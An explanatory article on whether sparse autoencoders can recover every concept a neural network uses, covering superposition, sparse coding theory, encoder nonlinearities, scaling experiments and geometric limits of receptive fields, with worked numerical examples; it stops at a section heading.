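# Can sparse autoencoders find all the concepts a neural network uses?

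## What a sparse autoencoder does and what finding every concept would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each item corresponds to a concept the larger network uses. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers have found items that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models, and to barbers and the shadows of dogs in vision models. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might find every concept a network uses, since nobody has to name the concepts in advance. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs do uncover all the concepts a network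 relies on, or whether each design favours concepts of a certain kind.

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token of text (a word or part of a word) or every patch of an image. A concept here means a property of the input that the network represents. One way to look for concepts is to check which inputs produce a large value in each entry of the activation, called a neuron. This works for some neurons in image classifiers, such as those that respond to curves. In large language models, neurons that respond to a single concept seem to be rare, and many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

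### Concepts as directions

One explanation is that networks store concepts along directions that need not line up with any neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in the form that most later work adopted. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation is

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each w is the direction that belongs to one concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The way networks compute gives some reason to expect such an arrangement. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the entries it receives, so it can pick out a concept stored along a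 direction in a single step.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version faces counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and recurrent networks of one type encode a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because finding a concept that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis "a useful approximation".

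Even for a single network, whether we find a concept can depend on how we define it. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples, told white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, while a probe for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, which seems to cap the number of concepts at n. A network can exceed the cap if it lets the directions overlap, and this is superposition: more concepts than dimensions, in overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three concepts in two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other:

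w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

We can read a concept back by taking the inner product of the activation with the concept's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero. If only concept 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The inner products are 2, −1 and −1, so the readout is 2, 0, 0, which is correct. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, the readout is 1, 1, 0, which identifies the right pair but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none of them is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation.

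So superposition helps a network only when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were absent 80% of the time it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, the concepts in a layer can outnumber its neurons, and any method that returns at most one direction per dimension, such as principal component analysis, will return too few directions.

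### From sparse coding to a one-step encoder

Recovering unknown directions from data is an older problem than neural network interpretability. Olshausen and Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 to reproduce the properties of neurons in the visual cortex. It treats each data point x as a sum of a few items from a dictionary. The dictionary is a matrix D, whose columns, the atoms, are usually directions of length 1. The code z lists how much of each atom goes into x. One looks for the dictionary D and the non-negative codes z that minimise

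Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

where the sum runs over all the data points. Here ‖x − Dz‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction Dz, R(z) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and the number λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

The example in the plane shows why the penalty is necessary. The three arrows add up to zero, so the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) all rebuild the activation (2, 0) without error, and only the penalty selects (2, 0, 0). A natural choice for R is L0, the number of nonzero entries, but that makes the problem NP-hard, so there is no known efficient way to solve it exactly. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Even with L1 and a finished dictionary, finding the best code for a new x takes an iterative search.

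An SAE drops the search. It computes the code in one step and rebuilds the activation in another:

z = g(Wᵀx + b),  x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix W, adds a learned vector b and applies a simple function g to produce the code z. Each entry of z is one latent, a unit whose activity is zero on most inputs. The decoder is a dictionary D as before, with a constant vector c added. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping the code sparse. The autoencoder normally has more latents than the activation has entries. For example, Hindupur and colleagues used 256 latents for the 128-entry activations of a small language model.

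The shortcut lets SAEs run with little compute, but it may miss a better code that a search would find. Shi and colleagues report another argument for the shortcut. A network has little more than weighted sums and simple nonlinearities to work with at each step, so if recovering a concept took a long search, the network might be unable to use that concept either. The researchers who made this argument did not test it.

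Three choices of g are standard. The table applies each to v = (3, 1.2, 0.4, −1), where v = Wᵀx + b.

| g | Value of each latent | Result for v | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | vᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU | vᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) with every θᵢ = 0.5 | L0 penalty |
| TopK | vᵢ if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | (3, 0, 0, 0) with k = 1 | the fixed number k |

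The L1 penalty used with ReLU is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also pushes the active ones towards zero, because it grows with the size of each latent's activity. Suppose one atom fits x perfectly with strength 2. Minimising (2 − z)² + λz gives z = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the latent's activity is 1.8 instead of 2.

JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage because its penalty counts active latents regardless of their size. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the L0 count. Training relies on slopes, but a count changes only in jumps. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) got around this problem with straight-through estimators, which replace the missing slope with an artificial one during training.

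TopK needs no penalty because the researcher sets k, the number of latents kept for each input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the main training loss is just the squared error. Because k is fixed, a simple input gets the same number of latents as a complicated one. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the choice of g limits which codes are possible and therefore which concepts a latent can isolate.

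### Scoring an SAE and scoring a latent

Two numbers usually describe an SAE as a whole, but neither measures whether it has found any particular concept. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The second measures the quality of the reconstruction, for example as normalised error, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data. A normalised error of 0 is perfect, 1 is no better than always predicting the mean, and 0.2 means that the reconstruction accounts for 80% of the variance. Allowing more active latents tends to lower the error, so lowering one number usually means raising the other.

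To ask about a concept, one needs labelled inputs. Hindupur and colleagues count a latent as active when its value exceeds 0.000001, and then check how well its activity picks out the inputs with a given label. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that have the label. Recall is the share of the labelled inputs on which the latent is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

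Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches show a dog, and a latent is active on 80 patches, 60 of which show a dog. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, so its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or 0.67. A latent that is active on all 1,000 patches has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.1, and an F1 of 0.18. A latent that is active on only 20 patches, all of which show a dog, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

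Five latents like the last one, each covering a different 20 of the dog patches, would together mark every dog patch without a mistake, yet none would score above 0.33.

### Three meanings of finding a concept

If concepts turn up one at a time, an SAE could reconstruct the three arrows in the plane perfectly using a dictionary of their opposites, −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃. Since the arrows add up to zero, w₁ is the sum of −w₂ and −w₃, so an input that contains only concept 1 activates latents 2 and 3. Likewise, concept 2 activates latents 1 and 3, and concept 3 activates latents 1 and 2. Each latent is therefore active for two of the three concepts, and if these are equally common, its best F1 is 0.67. Reconstruction error alone could not distinguish this dictionary from the original arrows, but a sparsity penalty would favour the original arrows because they need only one active latent per input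 instead of two.

On the strictest reading, the dictionary of opposites has found none of the three concepts. On that reading, a concept is found only if a single latent is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise, with an F1 near 1. This is what people have in mind when they describe an SAE as a list of concepts that one can look up, label and switch off.

On a looser reading, a concept also counts as found if a group of latents represents it together. Latents 2 and 3 together signal concept 1, so the dictionary of opposites passes, and so do the five narrow dog latents. (Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.) Some concepts can only be represented by a group. Plotting a position on a circle takes two numbers, and a latent supplies only one, along one direction. No single latent could therefore reproduce the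 whole circle of weekdays, although one might well match Tuesday. Finding the right group may be hard. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the set of active latents as a whole, and reports that when people edit a text, the change in this set does not track the change in meaning that a human reader would see.

On the weakest reading, an SAE finds a concept if a probe can still read that concept from the reconstruction, x̂. The information may nevertheless be spread over hundreds of latents with no recognisable pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore stress that good reconstruction and the recovery of a network's own concepts are separate results. They also warn that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent, since other latents may hold it. Even a low normalised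 error over the whole dataset does not guarantee that a concept survives in the reconstruction, because losing a concept that appears in one input in ten thousand could leave the average almost unchanged.

Whether an SAE can find all the concepts a network uses depends on what counts as finding them. The easiest standard to meet is that every concept survives in the SAE's reconstruction, since a large enough dictionary with enough active latents can rebuild almost anything. Requiring a separate latent for every concept is much stricter, and the circle of weekdays fails that test unless the seven days count as seven concepts. There is no agreed rule for counting concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They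 used the third, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

To show that a network uses a concept, one has to change the concept in the network's activations and see whether the output changes, because a concept can be present in an activation without playing any part in the computation. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Even with this kind of test, the usual evaluations can make an SAE look better than it is. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

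## The view that one large dictionary is enough

The most optimistic answer is that one SAE can find every concept a network uses if its dictionary is large enough and it trains on enough data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the newest version of this case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and also that each activation contains only a few concepts, none with a negative strength. If that is true, there is essentially only one way to break the activations down into a few concepts each. An SAE that reconstructs them well with few active latents would then have to use the network's own directions. A missing concept would only mean that the dictionary was too small or the concept too rare in the training data.

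Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the single word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until a tree appears on its own, which the speaker can only describe as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". That takes two words, whereas someone with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would need only one. If the situations are varied enough, an efficient vocabulary will have the separate words.

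### When a sparse code is unique

Some of the mathematics behind this view is older than SAEs. Suppose that we already know the dictionary, that its atoms have length 1, and that at most k of them are active in any activation. The coherence μ of the dictionary is the largest cosine between two different atoms, ignoring the sign. A classical theorem, which appears in *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014), guarantees that no activation has two such codes if

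μ < 1/(2k − 1).

To see why, suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2k atoms whose weighted sum is zero. Let c₁ be the largest weight, ignoring signs, and let w₁ be its atom. The inner product of the sum with w₁ is also zero, and its first term is c₁ because w₁ has length 1. Each of the other terms, of which there are at most 2k − 1, has size at most μ|c₁|. They can cancel the first term only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

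Each pair of the three arrows in the plane has a cosine of −0.5, so μ = 0.5. This is below the limit of 1 for k = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for k = 2. With two active atoms, codes can be ambiguous, because 2w₁ + 2w₂ equals −2w₃. An SAE avoids this ambiguity only because its codes cannot be negative.

SAEs of practical size fall far outside this guarantee. With k = 50, the limit on μ is 1/99, or about 0.010. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is already too large, and μ depends on the pair with the largest cosine. Among the roughly two billion pairs formed by 65,536 random directions, the largest cosine is roughly 0.1. With μ at 0.1, the theorem covers at most five active atoms.

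A better arrangement of the atoms would help, but only up to a point. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a lower limit on coherence, the Welch bound, which is about 1/√n for a very large dictionary in n dimensions. Even with a perfect arrangement in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem would therefore cover at most about 32 active atoms. Covering 50 would require more than 9,800 dimensions.

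A dictionary that fails the condition may still have unique codes. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also covers a sharper test that uses the spark, the smallest number of atoms that can cancel out in a weighted sum. A code with fewer active atoms than half the spark is unique. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a spark of 4,097, so any code with up to 2,048 active atoms is unique. However, the spark of a given dictionary is hard to compute, and a high spark only prevents two such codes from rebuilding exactly the same activation. Two very different codes might still rebuild almost the same activation, which matters because SAEs always leave some error.

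### Why recovery can succeed without the guarantee

The coherence condition is so strict because it covers the worst case, in which every overlap has the maximum size and all the errors have the same sign. In the earlier example of 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, if 50 concepts are present with strength 1 and we read one of them with an inner product, each of the other 49 can add an error. In the worst case, each error is 0.1 and they total 4.9, far more than the true value of 1. With random signs and typical sizes, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is usually around √49 × 0.016, or 0.11.

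A threshold of 0.5 would then separate present from absent concepts quite well. An absent concept would cross it about three times in a million, so the whole dictionary would produce about one false alarm in every five inputs. But a concept with a strength of 0.1 would be too weak to distinguish from the noise, and a dictionary of 34 million atoms would produce about 100 false alarms per input at the same threshold.

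Peng and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition than low coherence. They require every weighted sum of at most 2k atoms to be at least γ times as long as its vector of weights, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1, so cancellation can shorten a sparse sum but can't reduce it to zero. For a given k and γ, random directions very probably meet this condition even if the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

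So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary is also unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reconstructs every activation exactly must contain the same atoms, though perhaps in a different order. A smaller dictionary that does so must use at least twice as many atoms on some input. The condition on the inputs is demanding because every combination of K concepts has to occur, at many different strengths. With 1,000 concepts and K = 50, there are more than 10⁸⁴ combinations.

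Even if there is a unique answer, training might not reach it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proposed what they believe to be the first SAE training method with a proof that it recovers every concept. The method adjusts each latent's bias, the entry of b that determines how easily the latent becomes active, instead of using a sparsity penalty. It lowers the bias if the latent is active more often than a chosen target, and raises it if the latent is active on fewer than one input in a million. Ordinary training adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the reconstruction error. Because some concepts are common and others rare, the full version divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%.

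The proof covers a simplified version with a single target, a fixed negative bias and random concept directions. Training starts with a very large number of latents pointing in random directions, so for each concept, some latent happens to point more towards it than towards any other concept. The bias keeps this latent inactive on most inputs, and the inputs that activate it contain the concept unusually often. Each training step turns the latent towards those inputs. What they have in common adds up while the rest mostly averages out, and within a few steps the latent lines up almost exactly with the concept.

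For this to work, each input must contain only a few concepts, and their directions must be nearly perpendicular. The concepts must also be similarly common and reasonably strong when they appear. Finally, any two concepts must seldom appear together, which looks like the least realistic assumption for text. With n concepts, the share of one concept's appearances that also include a particular other concept must stay well below 1/√n. Chen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, where 1/√n is 1/16, and recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached that value. For a million concepts the limit would be one in a thousand, and surely far more than one in a thousand texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge also mention San Francisco.

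The theorem also requires roughly n × (1/p)^(1/h²) latents, where p is the target frequency and h is the strength that a concept reaches on a fair share of its inputs. If three equally strong concepts make up an activation of length 1, then 1/h² is about 3, and p = 0.01 gives a million latents per concept. With 50 equally strong concepts, the number is 10¹⁰⁰ per concept, although it falls quickly if each concept is the strongest by far on some of its inputs.

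In the synthetic experiments, a few latents per concept were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between this result and their proof to the proof's assumption that latents learn independently. In normal training, once one latent has learned a concept, that concept no longer adds to the reconstruction error, so the other latents get little training signal to learn it again. Chen and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, where it matched TopK in reconstruction at equal sparsity. The true concepts in that model are unknown, so they could not check whether the method recovered them.

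### What happened as dictionaries grew

The best-known attempt to reach more concepts with a larger dictionary is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the normalised error was at most 0.35.

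Many of the latents were abstract. One activated on mistakes in code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

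Larger dictionaries contained new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones, which is roughly what someone who thinks one large dictionary is enough would expect. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Still, the largest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. This method would have missed a latent that fell outside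 the top five or was poorly described, so 60% may be somewhat too low.

To see which concepts get a latent, the researchers took 100–200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They checked how often each name occurred in text and whether it had a latent. Common names nearly always had one, and very rare names usually didn't. The frequency at which a name's chance of having a latent passed 50% depended on how many latents were alive, meaning active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

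| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Alive | Frequency that gives a concept a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, or nearly three billion in all if 65% are dead. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary's size.

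The frequencies came from a simple text search, which doesn't distinguish the metal lead from the verb. The SAEs and the model were also trained on similar text, so the experiment can't show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because the model represents it weakly.

Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have found everything. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", even for the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the concepts in all layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also pointed out that a concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other latents. For example, New York City could be represented by "large non-capital city" together with "in New York state", which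 would count as finding it only on the looser readings.

Templeton and colleagues suggested that larger SAEs might extract the missing boroughs. This follows only if each borough has its own direction in the network, which the experiment did not establish. The frequency rule is based on things that are easy to name, so it may not hold for grammatical patterns or steps in a calculation. The layout of the dictionary is also evidence against treating the directions as random. The latents nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge were for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are likely to appear in the same texts. The overlaps are therefore largest among concepts that tend to appear together, where overlap is most harmful.

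### The same latents in different dictionaries

Peng and colleagues derive a similar dependence on frequency from their assumptions. A dictionary that is too small should recover the most common concepts first, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Their theorem guarantees that a concept is recovered if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary. The theorem assumes that the SAE comes close to the lowest possible error with a suitable number of active latents, and that no concept appears only when some other concept does. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption for families of broad and narrow concepts.

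The number of concepts a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows slowly with its size. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls in proportion to 1/i^α. For α above 1, a dictionary with m latents is guaranteed to recover on the order of m^(1−1/α) concepts. With α = 2 that is √m, so a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. Templeton and colleagues speculated that their frequency rule reflects Zipf's law, which corresponds to α = 1. The exponent is then zero, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Recovery in simulations was much better than the theorem guarantees.

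Peng and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. If small dictionaries already contain some of the network's own directions, those directions should reappear in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their atoms. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly near zero and never above 15%.

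Broad concepts sometimes lost their latent as the dictionary grew and regained it at larger sizes. The loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest, so too small a k may have caused it. Whether very wide dictionaries generally improve in this way depends on the training objective. These results fit the optimistic view well, but the remaining atoms had no such match, and even SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents.

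If concepts reflect the world more than the quirks of one network, similar latents should also appear in different networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on three vision models: DinoV2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and ViT, trained to classify images. "Universal" means that their SAE works across networks, not that it was designed to suit every kind of concept. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one code with 6,144 latents. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen network and uses the resulting code to approximate the activations of all three.

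More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often for all three networks, including latents for colours, curves, dog faces and bolts. But a latent can be active equally often for each network without being active on the same image patches. Among the 1,000 latents that contributed most to each network's reconstruction, only 27–34% of activations were shared by all three networks on average. For roughly the top hundred, the figure was above half. Latents that were often active for all three networks on the same patches also tended to contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a latent that is active on more patches will usually score higher on both measures.

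Joint training favors a common code, so it can make the networks look more alike than they are. A fairer test is whether SAEs trained separately on each network learn the same atoms. Thasarathan and colleagues found matches (cosine similarity above 0.5) for 23% of the shared atoms in SigLIP, 26% in DinoV2 and 38% in ViT, and found none for random vectors.

That is good evidence that some latents reflect more than one training run, but weak evidence that any dictionary is complete. Most of the shared atoms had no match in the separate SAEs, and some latents, such as those for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, were active only for DinoV2. Thasarathan and colleagues also used TopK encoders throughout, as did Peng and colleagues. If TopK cannot isolate a certain kind of concept, it would be missing from all of their dictionaries, however well these agreed with one another.

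## The view that the encoder decides which concepts can be found

Enlarging a dictionary adds latents, but the encoder computes all of them in the same way. Hindupur et al. (NeurIPS 2025) argue that this limits what an SAE can find, whatever its size. With ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, the activations that switch a latent on always fill a region of a certain shape. If a concept doesn't fit into such a region, no latent can represent it alone. They conclude that switching from one SAE design to another can expose some concepts and hide others.

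### An optimisation problem with another inside it

Sparse coding optimizes the non-negative code for each activation directly, whereas SAE training can change the codes only by changing the encoder that computes them.

Hindupur and colleagues describe this as bilevel optimisation, which means solving one optimisation problem with the solution to another as a constraint. For example, a city wants to set the road tolls that reduce congestion the most, but it can't choose the drivers' routes. Each driver solves their own problem by finding the cheapest route given the tolls, so the city has to choose tolls based on the routes drivers would take in response.

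For an SAE, the outer problem is sparse coding, which minimises Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z). The inner problem fixes the code for each activation:

z = argmin F(π, W, x), over all π in S.

Here π is a candidate code, S is the set of permitted codes, and argmin means the candidate that makes F smallest. In the simplest case, F is the squared distance ‖Wᵀx + b − π‖², so the encoder computes v = Wᵀx + b and outputs the permitted code nearest to v. Hindupur and colleagues call this last step a projection nonlinearity, and S is its projection set.

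The dictionary D doesn't appear in this inner problem. The encoder returns the permitted code nearest to v, which may not be the code that reconstructs x best. For a given dictionary, an SAE can therefore reconstruct x at most as well as sparse coding does.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) explains the gap by deriving the same encoders from the proximal gradient method, a standard iterative algorithm for sparse coding. Each step changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then applies the sparsity penalty. An SAE encoder has the same form as the first step when the code starts at all zeros, but it uses trained weights instead of weights taken from D.

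In the example of the three arrows in the plane, one step of the algorithm, with no penalty and a step size of 1, gives the readout (1, 1, 0) for concepts 1 and 2 at strength 2. The second step gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), the third gives (1.75, 1.75, 0), and further steps approach the correct code, (2, 2, 0). Training can't fully make up for the missing steps. Doubling the weights would correct (1, 1, 0), but it would also turn the correct code for concept 1 alone, (2, 0, 0), into (4, 0, 0).

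### The three standard encoders as projections

Suppose the encoder has computed v = (0.9, 0.4, −0.2). What each SAE does next depends on which codes it permits.

For ReLU, S is the non-negative orthant, the set of all codes without negative entries. The squared distance from v to a candidate code is a sum with one term per entry, so we can minimise each term separately. The entries 0.9 and 0.4 are already non-negative, so they stay the same, and the nearest non-negative number to −0.2 is 0. The projection is therefore (0.9, 0.4, 0), which is also what ReLU returns. This result predates current work on SAEs. *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2018) gave it as one example among many, and *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (2026) uses it as the simplest case of a general rule.

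For TopK, S contains the non-negative codes with at most k nonzero entries. Setting an entry of v to zero adds the square of that entry to the squared distance. With k = 1, keeping 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, while keeping 0.4 gives 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85, so the nearest permitted code is (0.9, 0, 0). With k = 2, it is (0.9, 0.4, 0), the same as for ReLU, because only two entries of v are positive. In general, the nearest permitted code keeps the k largest positive entries of v and sets the rest to zero.

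JumpReLU does not fit the pattern so neatly. With a threshold of 0.5 it returns only zeros and numbers above 0.5. If it were a projection onto those values, it would move 0.4 up to about 0.5, which is much closer than 0. Instead it returns 0. Hindupur and colleagues therefore split it into two parts,

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ),

where H is the step function, which replaces positive entries with 1 and all others with 0. In the example, v − θ is (0.4, −0.1, −0.7). The ReLU part is (0.4, 0, 0), the step part is 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0, 0), and together they give (0.9, 0, 0).

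Each part is a projection after a shift. For the step function, we add 0.5 to each entry of v − θ and then move each entry to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which projects the vector onto the corners of a cube. Here, adding 0.5 gives back (0.9, 0.4, −0.2), and the nearest corner is (1, 0, 0). Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same step function to write the L0 penalty, because its entries add up to the number of active latents.

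Zhu and colleagues derive JumpReLU from a single minimisation problem that penalises each active latent instead of restricting the set of codes. For each entry v of the vector, they choose the non-negative π that minimises ½(v − π)², plus a penalty of λ if π is not zero. Keeping a positive entry gives a total of λ and setting it to zero gives ½v², so keeping it gives the smaller total when v exceeds √(2λ). A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.125. An entry of 0.4 then becomes zero because ½v² is only 0.08, while an entry of 0.9 is kept because ½v² is 0.405.

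### Where each latent can be active

A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space in which it is active. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to the stimuli that make a neuron fire.

A ReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is its column of W. The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). The weights wᵢ determine the boundary's orientation, and bᵢ shifts it towards or away from the origin. A JumpReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > θᵢ, which also defines a half-space. Training can rotate and shift these boundaries, but they always stay flat.

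Three equally common concepts could have activations that form tight clusters along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A half-space can isolate the nearest or the farthest cluster but not the middle one, because any half-space that contains the middle cluster also contains at least one of the others. For example, a latent that is active beyond a distance of 1.5 has a recall of 1 for the middle concept but a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

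With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. Suppose the encoder has no bias b. Latent i then has a larger pre-activation than latent j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x > 0, so the boundary between them is flat and passes through the origin. For a group of k latents to be active together, each must have a larger pre-activation than each of the s − k others, where s is the total number of latents. That is k(s − k) conditions, or 3,840 for an SAE with 256 latents and k = 16. The points that satisfy them all form a pyramid that has its tip at the origin and extends outwards forever. A latent can be active as a member of many different groups, so its receptive field is a union of such pyramids.

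*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this union may consist of several pieces, although it always lies within the half-space where the latent's own entry of v is positive.

In the example of the three arrows, a latent with ReLU and no bias is active in the half-plane within 90° of its arrow, and any two of these half-planes overlap in a 60° wedge. With TopK and k = 1, each latent is active only within 60° of its arrow, so the three receptive fields divide the plane into 120° wedges that don't overlap. With k = 2, TopK gives the same regions as ReLU, because no activation has a positive inner product with all three arrows.

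Since all the pyramids have their tips at the origin, an activation's length doesn't affect which one it falls in. Doubling x doubles every entry of v and leaves their order unchanged. The clusters at distances 1, 2 and 3 all lie in the same direction, so TopK without a bias can't distinguish between them.

This conclusion depends on the encoder's bias. Hindupur and colleagues leave the bias out of their analysis of TopK. They note that implementations usually subtract a fixed vector from x first, which only moves the tips of all the pyramids to the same new point. But *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) includes a separate bias for each latent in its TopK encoder. With these biases, the boundaries need not meet at a single point.

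That allows each of the three clusters to have its own latent, including the middle one, which no half-space can isolate. Let t be the distance from the origin, and suppose that k = 1 and three latents have the values t, 2t − 1.5 and 3t − 4. At t = 1 these are 1, 0.5 and −1, so latent 1 is the largest. At t = 2 they are 2, 2.5 and 2, so latent 2 is the largest. At t = 3 they are 3, 4.5 and 5, so latent 3 is the largest.

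### From receptive fields to assumptions about concepts

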